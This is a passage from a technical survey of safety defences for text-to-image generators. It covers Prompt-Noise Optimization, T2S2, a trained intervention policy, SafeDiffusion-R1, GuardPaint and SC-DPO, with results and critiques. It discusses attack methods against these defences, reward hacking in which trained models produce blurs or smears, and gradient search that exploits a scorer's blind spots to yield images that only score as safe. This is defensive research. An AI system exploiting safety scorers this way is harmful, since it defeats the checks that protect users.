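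Since Q16 both chose and judged the images, the 43% at $k=10$ means that for 43% of prompts, none of the ten images passed. A system that rejected images instead of selecting among them would have refused those requests, while best-of-k returns the least bad image. The figure also leaves out unsafe images that Q16 wrongly passed.

Selection makes images slightly less faithful to the prompt. The usual measure of faithfulness is the *CLIP score*, the similarity between the CLIP features of the image and those of the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 it fell from 27.59 at $k=1$ to 26.65 at $k=40$. Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the score further, to 24.57 for a single image, but that image was about as likely to pass as the best of ten from the unmodified generator and took a tenth of the time. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone, presumably because many prompts that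 almost never produced a passing image without Safe Latent Diffusion's guidance sometimes produced one with it, which selection could then pick out.

### Prompt-Noise Optimization step by step

When safe images are too rare to find by drawing at random, a defender can search for one by following the gradient of the score. Peng and colleagues' Prompt-Noise Optimization does this for each prompt separately and leaves the generator's weights alone. It minimizes a loss based on $f(x_0)$, Q16's probability that the finished image $x_0$ is safe:

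$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toxic}} = 5 - 5f(x_0)$$

The loss ranges from 0 for an image that Q16 rates as certainly safe to 5 for one it rates as certainly unsafe. The full objective adds a penalty on noise that no longer looks randomly drawn, because such noise produces poor images.

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into its embedding $c$. The system draws five noise trajectories, generates an image from each, and starts from the trajectory whose image has the lowest loss.
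2. It checks whether the loss is below 2.5, which is the same as $f > 0.5$. If so, it stops and returns the image.
3. Otherwise it computes the gradient of the objective with respect to $c$ and the noise trajectory $\tau$, going back through Q16, the decoder and all 50 denoising steps.
4. An optimizer called AdamW, which adapts the step size for each number separately, changes $c$ and $\tau$ together in the direction that lowers the objective.
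5. The system generates a new image from the changed inputs and goes back to step 2, for at most 25 rounds.

The search continues for an image with $f = 0.1$, which has a loss of 4.5, but stops at $f = 0.51$, where the loss is 2.45. Peng and colleagues stop the search early to save time and to avoid what they call over-optimization, meaning drifting too far from the prompt. Stopping early also gives the search less opportunity to exploit Q16's errors. But many of the resulting images may be only just over the threshold, where Q16's classifications are least certain.

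After 25 rounds the algorithm returns its latest image even if the loss is still too high. Peng and colleagues write that the method "offers a guaranteed level of safety", but it does so only if the operator rejects images that never reach the threshold. Even then, the guarantee would cover only Q16's classification of the image.

### Why it changes both the noise and the embedding

The embedding mostly determines what an image shows, and the noise determines how, including the layout and details. If a prompt asks for a bloody scene, different noise gives a different bloody scene, so small changes to the noise barely affect the loss, and changing the noise alone isn't enough to remove the blood. Changing the embedding can remove it. But if only the embedding can change, the whole reduction in the loss has to come from it, and it may move so far that the image also loses harmless parts of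 the request.

Peng and colleagues make this precise with a linear approximation near the starting point. Write $g_c$ and $g_\tau$ for the gradients of the loss with respect to the embedding and the noise. To lower the loss by an amount $\Delta$, the embedding must move at least

$$\|\Delta c\| \ge \frac{\Delta + g_\tau\cdot\Delta\tau}{\|g_c\|}$$

The term $g_\tau\cdot\Delta\tau$ is negative when the noise moves in a direction that lowers the loss, which reduces the distance the embedding must move. Suppose the loss must fall by 2, and each unit of movement in the embedding lowers it by 1. On its own, the embedding must move two units. If the change in noise lowers the loss by 0.5, the embedding only has to move 1.5 units.

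The argument relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, while some prompts need many rounds. Peng and colleagues also argue that searching over both inputs can never do worse than searching over one, because it includes every solution the narrower search could find. That is true of the best possible value of the objective, but the objective does not measure faithfulness to the prompt. It does not penalize moving the embedding, so only the step size and early stopping keep the embedding near its starting point.

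The better support is their experiment, in which they removed one component at a time.

| Variant | Rated unsafe by Q16 | CLIP score | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 3% | 20.78 | 13.07 |
| Noise only | 20% | 26.66 | 27.71 |
| Both | 1% | 23.89 | 6.55 |
| Both, without the five-sample start | 2% | 19.52 | 9.65 |

These results match the explanation. Changing only the noise kept the images close to the prompt but left one in five unsafe. Changing only the embedding nearly always satisfied Q16 but strayed further from the prompt than changing both. (The noise-only average is above the stated limit of 25 rounds, so Peng and colleagues must have given that variant more time.)

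The five-sample start is a small part of the algorithm, but removing it lowered the CLIP score by more than four points, to below that of the embedding-only variant. A good starting trajectory may leave the optimizer much less distance to cover. So part of the method's success comes from ordinary selection, with $k=5$.

### Results and cost of Prompt-Noise Optimization

Peng and colleagues compared three step sizes with other defences on the same 331 prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 throughout. They ran each of the other methods ten times per prompt and used Q16 to pick the best image.

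| Method | Rated unsafe by Q16 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator, best of ten | 43% | 27.26 |
| Negative prompt (guidance away from a list of unwanted content), best of ten | 17% | 25.58 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, best of ten | 9% | 23.46 |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4o, best of ten | 5% | 18.28 |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, step size 0.01 | 12% | 25.82 |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization, step size 0.02 | 6% | 24.46 |
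| Prompt-Noise Optimization, step size 0.07 | 1% | 23.89 |

For each method in the table that brought the unsafe share below 30%, some version of Prompt-Noise Optimization was both safer and closer to the prompt, and far closer in the comparison with prompt rewriting. The operator can adjust the step size, with smaller steps keeping more of the prompt but leaving more images unsafe. The figure for prompt rewriting needs caution because Peng and colleagues report an unsafe share of 5% overall but between 18% and 52% in each of the seven I2P categories, and those cannot both describe the same images.

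The main weakness of the comparison is that Q16 was used both to supply the gradient and to evaluate the results. Q16 by definition classifies an image as safe once the optimizer lowers its loss below 2.5, so the 1% mainly shows that the optimization works. A panel of vision-language models not used in the optimization also rated these images the safest, which makes it less likely that the method merely exploited Q16's errors.

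The breakdown by category shows that Q16 detects nudity poorly. Even for the unmodified generator, it rated only 12% of the best-of-ten images in the sexual category unsafe, against 68% in the shocking category. The near-zero result for sexual content is therefore little evidence that the method removes it. An operator can use a different scorer, though. When Peng and colleagues used the one they had trained to recognize nudity, the share of sexual-category images that scorer rated unsafe fell from 69% to 2%.

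Some of the published examples also show how much the meaning of "safe" depends on the scorer. A prompt for a train covered with graffiti produced a train without graffiti. A prompt for a pile of pills with a skull made of smoke produced only the pills. A prompt for a cartoon zombie schoolgirl produced a picture of an ordinary teenager. Some users would see these changes as corrections, and others as the removal of harmless content.

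The method also works on newer generators, though less completely. The share of images that Q16 classified as unsafe fell from 91% to 15% for SDXL, from 78% to 11% for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 44% to 3% for FLUX, a larger model with 12 billion parameters. The CLIP score for Stable Diffusion 3 dropped from 28.53 to 23.02.

More than 60% of the hard prompts reached a safe verdict within three rounds, in under 20 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The average time was similar to that of best-of-ten. Memory is a larger obstacle than time, as peak use rose from about 8 to 13 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 23 to 40 for SDXL and from 35 to 68 for FLUX.

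Users with harmless prompts hardly notice the method. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average generation time rose from 2.52 to 2.55 seconds and the CLIP score fell from 27.27 to 27.25. Generating five starting images would take over 12 seconds, so the system evidently skips that search when the first image passes. Q16 rated 3% of the original images unsafe, and the method changed those until Q16 rated none unsafe. Q16 often flags harmless images, so some of those changes were probably unnecessary.

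### Acting on an unfinished image

Prompt-Noise Optimization can detect an unsafe image only after the image is finished. But the generator computes an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the final image at every denoising step. Han and Lee found that with 15 of 50 steps left, the CLIP features of the estimate and the final image had a cosine similarity above 0.90, and with ten left it was above 0.95. A scorer can therefore warn that an image is likely to be unsafe while there are still steps left to change it.

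*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) uses this warning to decide when to optimize. Its method, T2S2, compares each estimate's CLIP features with those of a list of prohibited concepts. Generation continues as long as every similarity stays below a threshold. When one first reaches the threshold, T2S2 takes a few gradient steps on the prompt embedding, then restarts from the same noise with the new embedding. The gradient passes through only one denoising step, which saves most of the memory that Prompt-Noise Optimization uses.

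T2S2 changes only the embedding, an approach that altered the image too much in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Sakurai and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting the form of the change. The embedding is a table with one row of numbers per token, and T2S2 can add to each row only a mixture of the same 32 patterns, which it learns as it runs. In their tests, this balanced safety and image quality better than unrestricted changes did. The problem with optimizing the embedding alone may therefore be partly that the changes are unrestricted.

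On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of I2P images in which NudeNet detected nudity fell from 9.7% to 3.2% with the larger of two compute budgets. The optimization did not use NudeNet. The starting rate is low because the test used all of I2P, and most of its prompts are not about nudity. Median time ranged from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds on a set of adversarial prompts, depending on the budget, and stayed at 1.8 to 1.9 seconds on harmless captions.

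The method works less well when the list of prohibitions is long. Image quality held up when the researchers added two cartoon characters to a list that began with nudity, but dropped sharply when they added the style of Picasso. They suggest that each addition shrinks the region of embeddings that satisfies every prohibition, until the search ends up with embeddings unlike any real prompt. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) responds to a warning by locating the unsafe region of an intermediate image and repainting only that part, instead of changing the embedding.

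### A policy trained to intervene

Both optimization methods start from scratch for every prompt. Han and Lee instead train a small neural network, called a policy, to decide during generation how strongly to intervene. Once trained, the policy needs no gradients.

The policy needs an estimate of how dangerous the current image is becoming. Han and Lee's full scorer decodes $\hat{x}_0$ into pixels and averages two ratings, with a weight of 0.4 on NudeNet and 0.6 on OpenAI's moderation service. Doing that repeatedly during generation would be slow, so they trained a *latent probe*, a network with about 400,000 parameters that predicts the combined rating directly from the latent. They trained it on 5,000 ordinary generations. The probe missed 4% of unsafe cases when the policy was not altering the images and 6% when it was.

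To intervene, the system makes three noise predictions: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt, and one with text that names unsafe concepts. Subtracting the first from each of the others gives a prompt direction $\Delta^c$ and an unsafe direction $\Delta^u$. At each position $j$ in the latent, the system keeps the unsafe direction only if the prompt is pushing the same way and the unsafe push is at least 0.05. It then takes the smaller of the two pushes:

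$$d_j = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta^u_j)\,\min(|\Delta^c_j|,|\Delta^u_j|)$$

Everywhere else $d_j = 0$. This masking is meant to leave alone the parts of the request that have nothing to do with the unsafe concepts. The policy then chooses an intervention strength $a$ between 0 and 1, and the generator continues with the altered prediction

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon^{\text{base}} - 3a\,d$$

where $\epsilon^{\text{base}}$ is the usual guided prediction. Suppose that at one position the prompt pushes by 0.10 and the unsafe text by 0.30. Then $d_j = 0.10$, and a strength of 0.5 subtracts 0.15. If the unsafe text pushed by −0.30 instead, that position would not change at all.

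Han and Lee's guidance multiplies the prompt direction by 7.5, and the policy can subtract at most 3 times that direction, so it can cancel no more than 40% of the guidance at any position. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy acts at only nine of the 50 steps. These limits keep images close to what the generator would have made without the policy, but they may also be one reason why many images remain unsafe.

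Training uses two kinds of reward. After each intervention, the policy receives a reward for any drop in the probe's danger score, with more weight on later steps, where the estimate is more reliable. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 earns 0.3 times a weight that rises from 0.1 to 1. Han and Lee subtract one penalty for the strength of the intervention and another for moving the latent away from where it would have gone. The strength penalty is at most 0.001, so the second must be the main limit on the interventions. When the image is finished, the policy receives a final reward for an attractive picture that matches the prompt, minus the full scorer's danger rating. Han and Lee train the policy with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 20,000 generations, using 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions.

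The method depends heavily on the step rewards. Without them, the policy must learn from the final result alone which of its nine interventions helped, and the unsafe share on ordinary I2P prompts was 31%, compared with 19% for the complete method in the same experiment. Removing the final reward had little effect on safety but lowered image quality. Removing the mask raised the unsafe share to 23%, and removing the policy's memory of earlier steps raised it to 22%. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because Han and Lee's main results give 21%, not 19%, for what appears to be the same complete method on the same test.

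The main test used 647 I2P prompts that were not in the training set, along with versions that Han and Lee altered using four published attack methods. The table shows the share of images that the full scorer rated unsafe. SAFREE, a defence that needs no training, works mainly by filtering unsafe meaning out of the prompt embedding.

| Generator and prompts | No defence | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | SAFREE | Trained policy |
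|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary | 41% | 23% | 21% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 49% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 2, ordinary | 42% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2, adversarial | 47% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary | 44% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, adversarial | 52% | 25% | 23% | 19% |

The policy roughly halves the share of unsafe images on ordinary prompts, but so do the two simpler defences, and it leads SAFREE by at most one percentage point. Its lead is larger on adversarial prompts, at two to four points. Han and Lee report that the difference from SAFREE in the underlying danger scores is statistically significant on all three generators. When scored with Q16, which they did not use in training, the policy came first or level with SAFREE in each setting, with similar percentages.

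The remaining risk is considerable. Han and Lee also report the expected highest danger score among 25 images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ordinary prompts, the policy lowered this score from 0.95 to 0.68, still well above the 0.5 threshold.

The policy succeeds more clearly at preserving image quality. The usual measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy raised FID from 14.43 to 15.76, while SAFREE raised it to 17.12 and Safe Latent Diffusion to 18.79.

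The policy performs best against attacks that begin partway through generation, in which an attacker with access to the generator's internals changes both the prompt and the latent. In the worst case for the unmodified generator, 72% of images were unsafe, and the policy reduced this to 33%. Against attacks late in the process, it reduced the unsafe share only to 48%, because few steps remained to correct the image. Han and Lee also ran an *adaptive test*, in which the attack is optimized against the defence being tested. When they targeted the probe and policy together, the probe missed 17% of unsafe cases and Q16 rated 35% of the images unsafe. These attacks require control over the latent, which an ordinary user of an online service does not have.

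The share of unsafe images depends heavily on how often the policy acts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, acting at every step gave an unsafe share of 17% and took 4.35 seconds per image. Acting at every fifth step, the setting in the main test, gave 21% in 2.05 seconds, and at every sixth step the share rose to 34%. For Stable Diffusion 3, Han and Lee chose every fourth step, which gave 23% in 1.15 seconds. Acting at every third step would have lowered the share substantially, to 17%, and taken 1.42 seconds, about a quarter of a second longer.

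### What each method needs and costs

| Method | Access at run time | Training beforehand | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Finished image and a verdict | None beyond the scorer | One generation per attempt |
| Best-of-k | Finished images and a score | None beyond the scorer | 24.5 s for ten images |
| Prompt-Noise Optimization | Gradients through the scorer and the whole generation | None beyond the scorer | Under 20 s for over 60% of hard prompts, 2.55 s for harmless ones |
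| T2S2 | Gradients through the scorer and one denoising step | None beyond CLIP and a list of concepts | 1.9–7.1 s for unsafe prompts, 1.8–1.9 s for harmless ones |
| Trained policy | Ability to change noise predictions | Probe and policy, separately for each generator | 2.05 s with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

The times come from different computers and prompt sets, so only large differences are meaningful. The unsafe percentages are even less comparable, since Prompt-Noise Optimization's 1% and the trained policy's 21% come from different prompts and judges.

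The options depend first on access to the generator. A company that builds on somebody else's image service sees only finished images, so it can reject or select them but can't steer them. An operator that runs its own generator can use any of the five.

The next consideration for such an operator is how common malicious prompts are. Suppose they make up 1% of requests and each takes Prompt-Noise Optimization about as long as generating ten images. The average request then takes about 2.8 seconds, compared with 24.5 if the service generates ten images for everyone. Rejection with retries also adds little time on harmless prompts, because it stops at the first image that passes. The trained policy adds a small, predictable amount of computation to every request, which suits a service that needs a steady response time.

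Safety rules also change. An operator can switch to a new scorer immediately with Prompt-Noise Optimization, or add a concept to T2S2's list. The trained policy depends on a probe that imitates particular scorers, so a new rule requires new ratings and retraining. Han and Lee acknowledge that the probe inherits those scorers' blind spots, and that a single intervention strength may not be enough for prompts that combine several kinds of harm.

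Rejection can follow any of the other methods, and it is most useful after steering. On the 331 hard prompts, a service that drew ten images and rejected those that failed Q16 would have refused 43% of requests, while one that first ran Prompt-Noise Optimization would have refused about 1%. Any harmful images that still got through would be ones that Q16 wrongly passed as safe. Steering could make such images more common than among random draws, in which case the service would refuse fewer requests but let through more harmful images than rejection alone.

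## Training the generator against a safety score

Steering requires a new search for every malicious prompt. A developer can instead train the generator once on the safety score, until the images it produces without steering score well. The developer must choose a reward for this training, and the usual one makes matters worse.

### Why rewarding fidelity to the prompt backfires

Reinforcement learning for image generators commonly rewards images that match the prompt, using a measure such as the CLIP score. When the prompt is malicious, the best match is an unsafe image. For example, if a prompt asks for a bloody scene and the generator produces 16 images, the bloodiest is likely to get the highest reward, and training makes such images more common.

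A developer can avoid this by training only on harmless prompts. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) object in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that the generator then never learns how to respond to malicious ones. Their method keeps malicious prompts in the training set and changes the text that the reward compares the image to.

### Comparing the image with a safer request

The method needs a direction in embedding space that runs from unsafe to safe. Kumar and colleagues wrote five safe descriptions, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, all sexual. They encoded these with HPSv2, a CLIP-style model trained on human preferences between images, and averaged each group. The safety direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length one:

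$$v = \frac{\bar z_{\text{safe}} - \bar z_{\text{unsafe}}}{\|\bar z_{\text{safe}} - \bar z_{\text{unsafe}}\|}$$

If a prompt's embedding $z_T$ has a negative product with $v$, the method treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts the embedding towards safety. The reward is the cosine similarity between the image's features $z_I$ and this steered target:

$$z_T' = \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\|z_T + \alpha v\|}, \qquad r = z_I \cdot z_T'$$

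The steering strength $\alpha$ is 0.5. Other prompts keep the ordinary reward $z_I \cdot z_T$. The generator always receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce an image that fits a safer prompt when given a malicious one.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the first for safety and the second for subject matter, so that $v = (1, 0)$. A malicious prompt lies at (−0.28, 0.96). Adding $0.5v$ gives (0.22, 0.96), and rescaling to length one gives about (0.223, 0.975). Three possible images then score as follows:

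| Image | Features | Ordinary reward | Steered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, exactly as requested | (−0.28, 0.96) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Safe, same subject | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Safe, unrelated subject | (1, 0) | −0.28 | 0.22 |

With steering, the safe image of the same subject scores highest. The unrelated image still scores badly, so the generator gains little by ignoring the request. The safe image overtakes the exact match only because $\alpha$ is larger than 0.28, the prompt's distance into the unsafe side. For a more extreme prompt at (−0.6, 0.8), the exact match would still score higher, with 0.87 against 0.72 for its safe counterpart at (0.6, 0.8).

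For any given unsafe prompt, the steered reward in Kumar and colleagues' method is proportional to $z_I\cdot z_T + \alpha\, z_I\cdot v$, which is fidelity to the prompt plus a weighted safety score. They present the method as needing no trained safety classifier, but the second term works much like Q16, which also ranks images along a single direction in CLIP's feature space. The reward can therefore have the same kind of blind spots, although its direction comes from eight phrases rather than labelled images.

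### From rewards to new weights

To train on this reward, Kumar and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that came from work on language models. For each prompt the generator produces a group of images, 16 in the main experiments. The algorithm compares each reward $r_k$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to get an *advantage*:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma + \delta}$$

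The constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. If four images score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30, the mean is 0.24 and the advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Harmless prompts typically receive rewards of 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit images receive less than 0.08 under the steered reward. Without the normalization, malicious prompts would dominate the updates.

The normalization can also amplify quirks of the score. If all 16 images are about equally unsafe, these quirks cause most of the differences in reward, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those in a group whose images differ widely in safety.

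The weights then change so that images with positive advantages become more likely. This is possible because the sampler adds fresh noise at each denoising step, which gives every step a definite probability under the current weights. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a step's probability under the new weights to its probability when the image was made. The update maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

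with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Once a step in a well-rewarded image has become 0.01% more probable, raising its probability further gains nothing. The generator therefore moves in very small steps and keeps producing new images to score, while a KL penalty also limits how far it drifts. The algorithm needs only the reward itself and not its gradient, so a developer could use a scorer whose internals are hidden.

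Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts written by a language model and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, position and colour of objects. They trained about 2.4 million added parameters, less than 0.3% of the denoising network's size. A run took about 72 GPU-hours.

### Results of SafeDiffusion-R1

Kumar and colleagues report two main versions. One uses both safe and unsafe descriptions, and the other, called "Unsafe Anchor", uses only the unsafe ones. They test with the I2P prompts.

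| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Both kinds of description | Unsafe descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude body parts that NudeNet detected | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Images that Q16 rated inappropriate | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Sexual category | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Violence category | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Illegal activity category | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |

The paper's abstract reports 18.07% and 15 detections together, but no single model achieved both. The version with 18.07% had 31 detections, while two earlier methods in the same comparison had 18 and 23.

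Violence fell sharply even though the malicious training prompts were all about nudity. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as generalization to new kinds of harm. But two of the five safe descriptions rule out violence, gore or weapons, so the reward may have reduced violence directly. The version without those descriptions improved much less on violence, which fits this explanation.

Neither Q16 nor NudeNet supplied the reward, so both can serve as independent checks. Q16 and HPSv2 both follow CLIP's general design, however, and may share some errors. NudeNet uses a different kind of network, so the fall in its detections is stronger evidence that training did more than exploit the reward, at least for nudity.

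The trained model's score also rose from 42.08% to 47.83% on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images show the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Accuracy on prompts for two objects rose from about 40% to 61%, while counting got slightly worse. Most of the overall gain probably comes from the 7,100 harmless training prompts, which resemble GenEval's own. Training on nudity prompts alone raised the score to 44.12%, so removing nudity did not harm performance on GenEval.

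Training raised FID on COCO captions from 37.35 to 52.28, which means the statistics of the generated images moved further from those of real photographs. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on generated images and argue that FID is a poor measure of visible quality. But several earlier methods stayed below 41, so the training changed ordinary images more than necessary.

The paper provides very little evidence on adversarial prompts. It reports no attack success rate, and its closest equivalent to a test uses prompts reworded with synonyms, fewer keywords or negation. Kumar and colleagues show that the safety scores of these prompts rise as $\alpha$ increases, but this has to happen, because adding $v$ to an embedding always brings it closer to $v$. The result doesn't show what the trained generator draws when an attacker has optimized the prompt.

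### Rewards that ruined the images

Kumar and colleagues also compared several rewards on their nudity prompts. "Unsafe score" is the average NudeNet score. Lower is better for both unsafe score and FID.

| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Match harmless prompts, avoid matching malicious ones | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
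| The same, plus a fixed penalty from a vision-language model | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Only avoid matching malicious prompts | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Steered reward | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The fourth reward multiplies the CLIP score by −1 on malicious prompts and includes no harmless ones. A generator can satisfy it with any image that fails to match the prompt, and this one produced blurred pictures with distorted colours and no recognizable structure. A blur contains no nudity, so these images are not false-safe, but the unsafe score alone would make the run look like a success. Another variant replaced the short list of descriptions with a long, varied, chatbot-written one, and its GenEval score fell to 10.8%.

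Dhoot and colleagues had the same problem with GuardPaint and had to cap the reward. GuardPaint repaints unsafe regions during generation and leaves the image generator's weights unchanged. It instead trains a separate *inpainter*, a model that fills in a masked part of a picture. The inpainter generates five replacements for each unsafe region, and the system accepts the best one only if an auditor network, which checks for nudity and violence, rates it safer and its quality and fidelity are good enough.

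The inpainter first learned from about 2,000 examples of safe repairs. In the second stage, the trainable inpainter and a frozen copy each reconstructed the masked part of a training image from noise. The reward depended on the difference in their errors:

$$g = \text{error of the frozen copy} - \text{error of the trained inpainter}$$

Training rewarded the inpainter for reconstructing safe images better than the frozen copy did (a positive $g$). It rewarded worse reconstructions of unsafe images (a negative $g$), because the inpainter should no longer reproduce the harmful content.

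The reward grew as the reconstruction got further from the original image. Putting clothing over a nude body increased the reward, as intended, but so did a grey smear, and the inpainter could get a very large reward by suppressing everything inside the mask. To limit this, Dhoot and colleagues capped the reward on unsafe images at 1.5 times the average size of the reward for such images in the same training batch.

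The cap was one of several repairs. Under an earlier training method, the inpainter had filled the masked regions with uniform blue patches. After Dhoot and colleagues added penalties for changing the rest of the picture, it began to smudge hands, feet and other body parts instead. They then added a penalty that is zero until the squared error between the inpainter's output and the frozen copy's exceeds 0.02, and that grows with the square of the excess. An error of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.0009, and an error of 0.10 gives one about seven times as large.

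In the final run, the inpainter was still smudging at step 1,000 but was painting clothes by around step 2,000. Runs that skipped the first stage collapsed into smudging and never recovered. The examples of safe repairs seem to have mattered because penalties can rule out bad solutions without making a good one easy to find.

The complete system lowered the success rate of SneakyPrompt, an automated attack, from 7.00% to 1.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 8.25% to 6.99% on FLUX. These figures include the effects of the auditor and of choosing among five repairs, so they don't measure how much the inpainter's training contributed.

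### Learning from fixed pairs of images

A developer can also train the generator on a fixed set of image pairs. In *direct preference optimization*, each training example has a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected one. Training improves the generator's denoising of the preferred image relative to the rejected one, measured against the original generator. The generator produces no images to score during training, so the training process can't search for images that exploit the score.

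Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, use a safety score to decide which image in each pair is preferred. Their method, SC-DPO, ranks the two by a combined reward:

$$R_\lambda(T,I) = R(T,I) - \lambda\,C(I)$$

Here $R$ is PickScore's estimate of how much people would like image $I$ for prompt $T$, and $C$ is a safety cost that rises with harm. Suppose a harmful image has a preference score of 21 and a safety cost of 10, while the safe image paired with it has a preference score of 20 and a safety cost of 0. At $\lambda = 0.15$, the harmful image's total is 19.5, so the safe image has the higher total. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the harmful image's total is 20.5, and training would push the generator toward it.

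The cost model is a small trainable layer on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. Ruan and colleagues trained it on 80,000 image pairs that GPT-4o had labelled for harm. They also pulled the costs of harmless images towards a common value, because two harmless images usually differ very little in preference score, and a large difference in their safety costs could outweigh human preferences.

The generator's own training set has 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 for harmless ones. For each harmful prompt, SDXL made an unsafe image, GPT-4 rewrote the prompt in milder terms, and SDXL altered the image to match. Because the two images share most of their layout, the generator mainly learns what to remove and what to put in its place. The safe image gives it a target, which the pure penalties lacked.

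On 1,000 I2P prompts, the average percentage of inappropriate images fell from 35.49% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 17.07%. This result is not directly comparable with SafeDiffusion-R1's 18.07% because the prompts and starting rates differ. The rate for shocking images fell from 41.94% to 11.33%, but the rate for illegal activity rose from 10.18% to 19.81%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their data had too few examples of illegal activity. The other defences in their table also raised the illegal activity rate, but by less.

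The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between safety and fidelity. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 lowered the inappropriate percentage from 26.04% to 22.12% and hardly changed the CLIP score. Raising it further to 0.25 lowered the inappropriate percentage by less than one more percentage point and reduced the CLIP score by about half a point. (The 22.12% comes from the same setting as the 17.07% above, and the paper does not explain the difference.) At the chosen setting, the CLIP score on COCO captions matched the original generator's 26.6.

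Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues tested prompts from automated attacks. With SC-DPO, 5.5% of the images from SneakyPrompt's prompts were inappropriate, compared with 9.0% with the next-best defence. For a stronger attack, MMA, the figures were 30.2% and 33.8%.

Fixed pairs prevent one kind of over-optimization, because the generator cannot produce new images that exploit the cost model's errors. But if the cost model rates an unsafe image in the data as safe, that image may still become the preferred one. Kumar and colleagues also object that fixed data cannot reveal new kinds of unsafe image that appear as the generator changes. In SC-DPO, a different model, SDXL, made the harmful pairs used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5.

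### What training gains and loses

The clearest gain is speed. Once SafeDiffusion-R1 or SC-DPO has finished training, generating an image takes no longer than before, and the system needs no scorer in memory. SafeDiffusion-R1 took 72 GPU-hours to train, which is roughly the time Prompt-Noise Optimization would need to process 10,000 malicious prompts at about 25 seconds each, though the two teams used different hardware. A busy service could pass that number quickly. GuardPaint still adds time to each image because its trained inpainter runs during generation. On ten adversarial prompts, it took an average of 28 to 35 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on how many corrections it could make, and about two minutes or more with FLUX.

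Training also suits generators that developers release for anyone to download, because a user can delete a separate safety checker, but the trained behaviour is part of the weights. This behaviour also does not depend on a single sampling method. Kumar and colleagues tried nine, and the unsafe score on their nudity prompts fell almost to zero with all of them.

Training also builds the score's errors into the generator's weights. The generator may then repeat an error on every similar prompt, and correcting it means training again. During steering, an error affects one image, and the operator can switch to a better scorer the same day. If Q16 had supplied the reward, for example, training would have done little to discourage nudity, because Q16 often fails to recognize it.

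Errors unrelated to safety can enter the generator the same way. SafeDiffusion-R1's reward comes from HPSv2, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimizing for HPS changed the apparent race of people in images. Training on such a reward could make that shift permanent, even for harmless prompts. None of the measures Kumar and colleagues report would detect it.

A trained generator also gives no warning when it produces an unsafe image. An operator can still check the finished images, but should use a scorer with different weaknesses from the one used in training. The unsafe images that the generator still produces after training are more likely to be ones that the original scorer rates as safe, and checking with the same scorer would miss them.

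## Optimization that yields images which only score as safe

Defenders optimize a safety score to remove harm from an image, but optimization can favor any change that raises the score. Blurred pictures satisfied one of the training rewards in the previous section, and GuardPaint needed a cap because grey smears satisfied another. Those failures were easy to see. A false-safe image is worse because it still shows the harm and the score doesn't reveal it.

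### Why a gradient search finds a scorer's errors

A scorer is most reliable on images like the ones it was trained on. If none of those images contains a certain fine texture, the texture still affects the score, but no label has ever corrected that effect. The error does little harm when the generator samples images at random, because the texture rarely appears. A gradient search can find it quickly because it follows the changes that raise the score most, including changes that never occurred in training.

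Each of these effects can be tiny. Write the scorer's probability $p$ that an image is safe as a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 50%. Close to a given image, the logit depends roughly linearly on the $n$ numbers in the latent:

$$\Delta\,\text{logit} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

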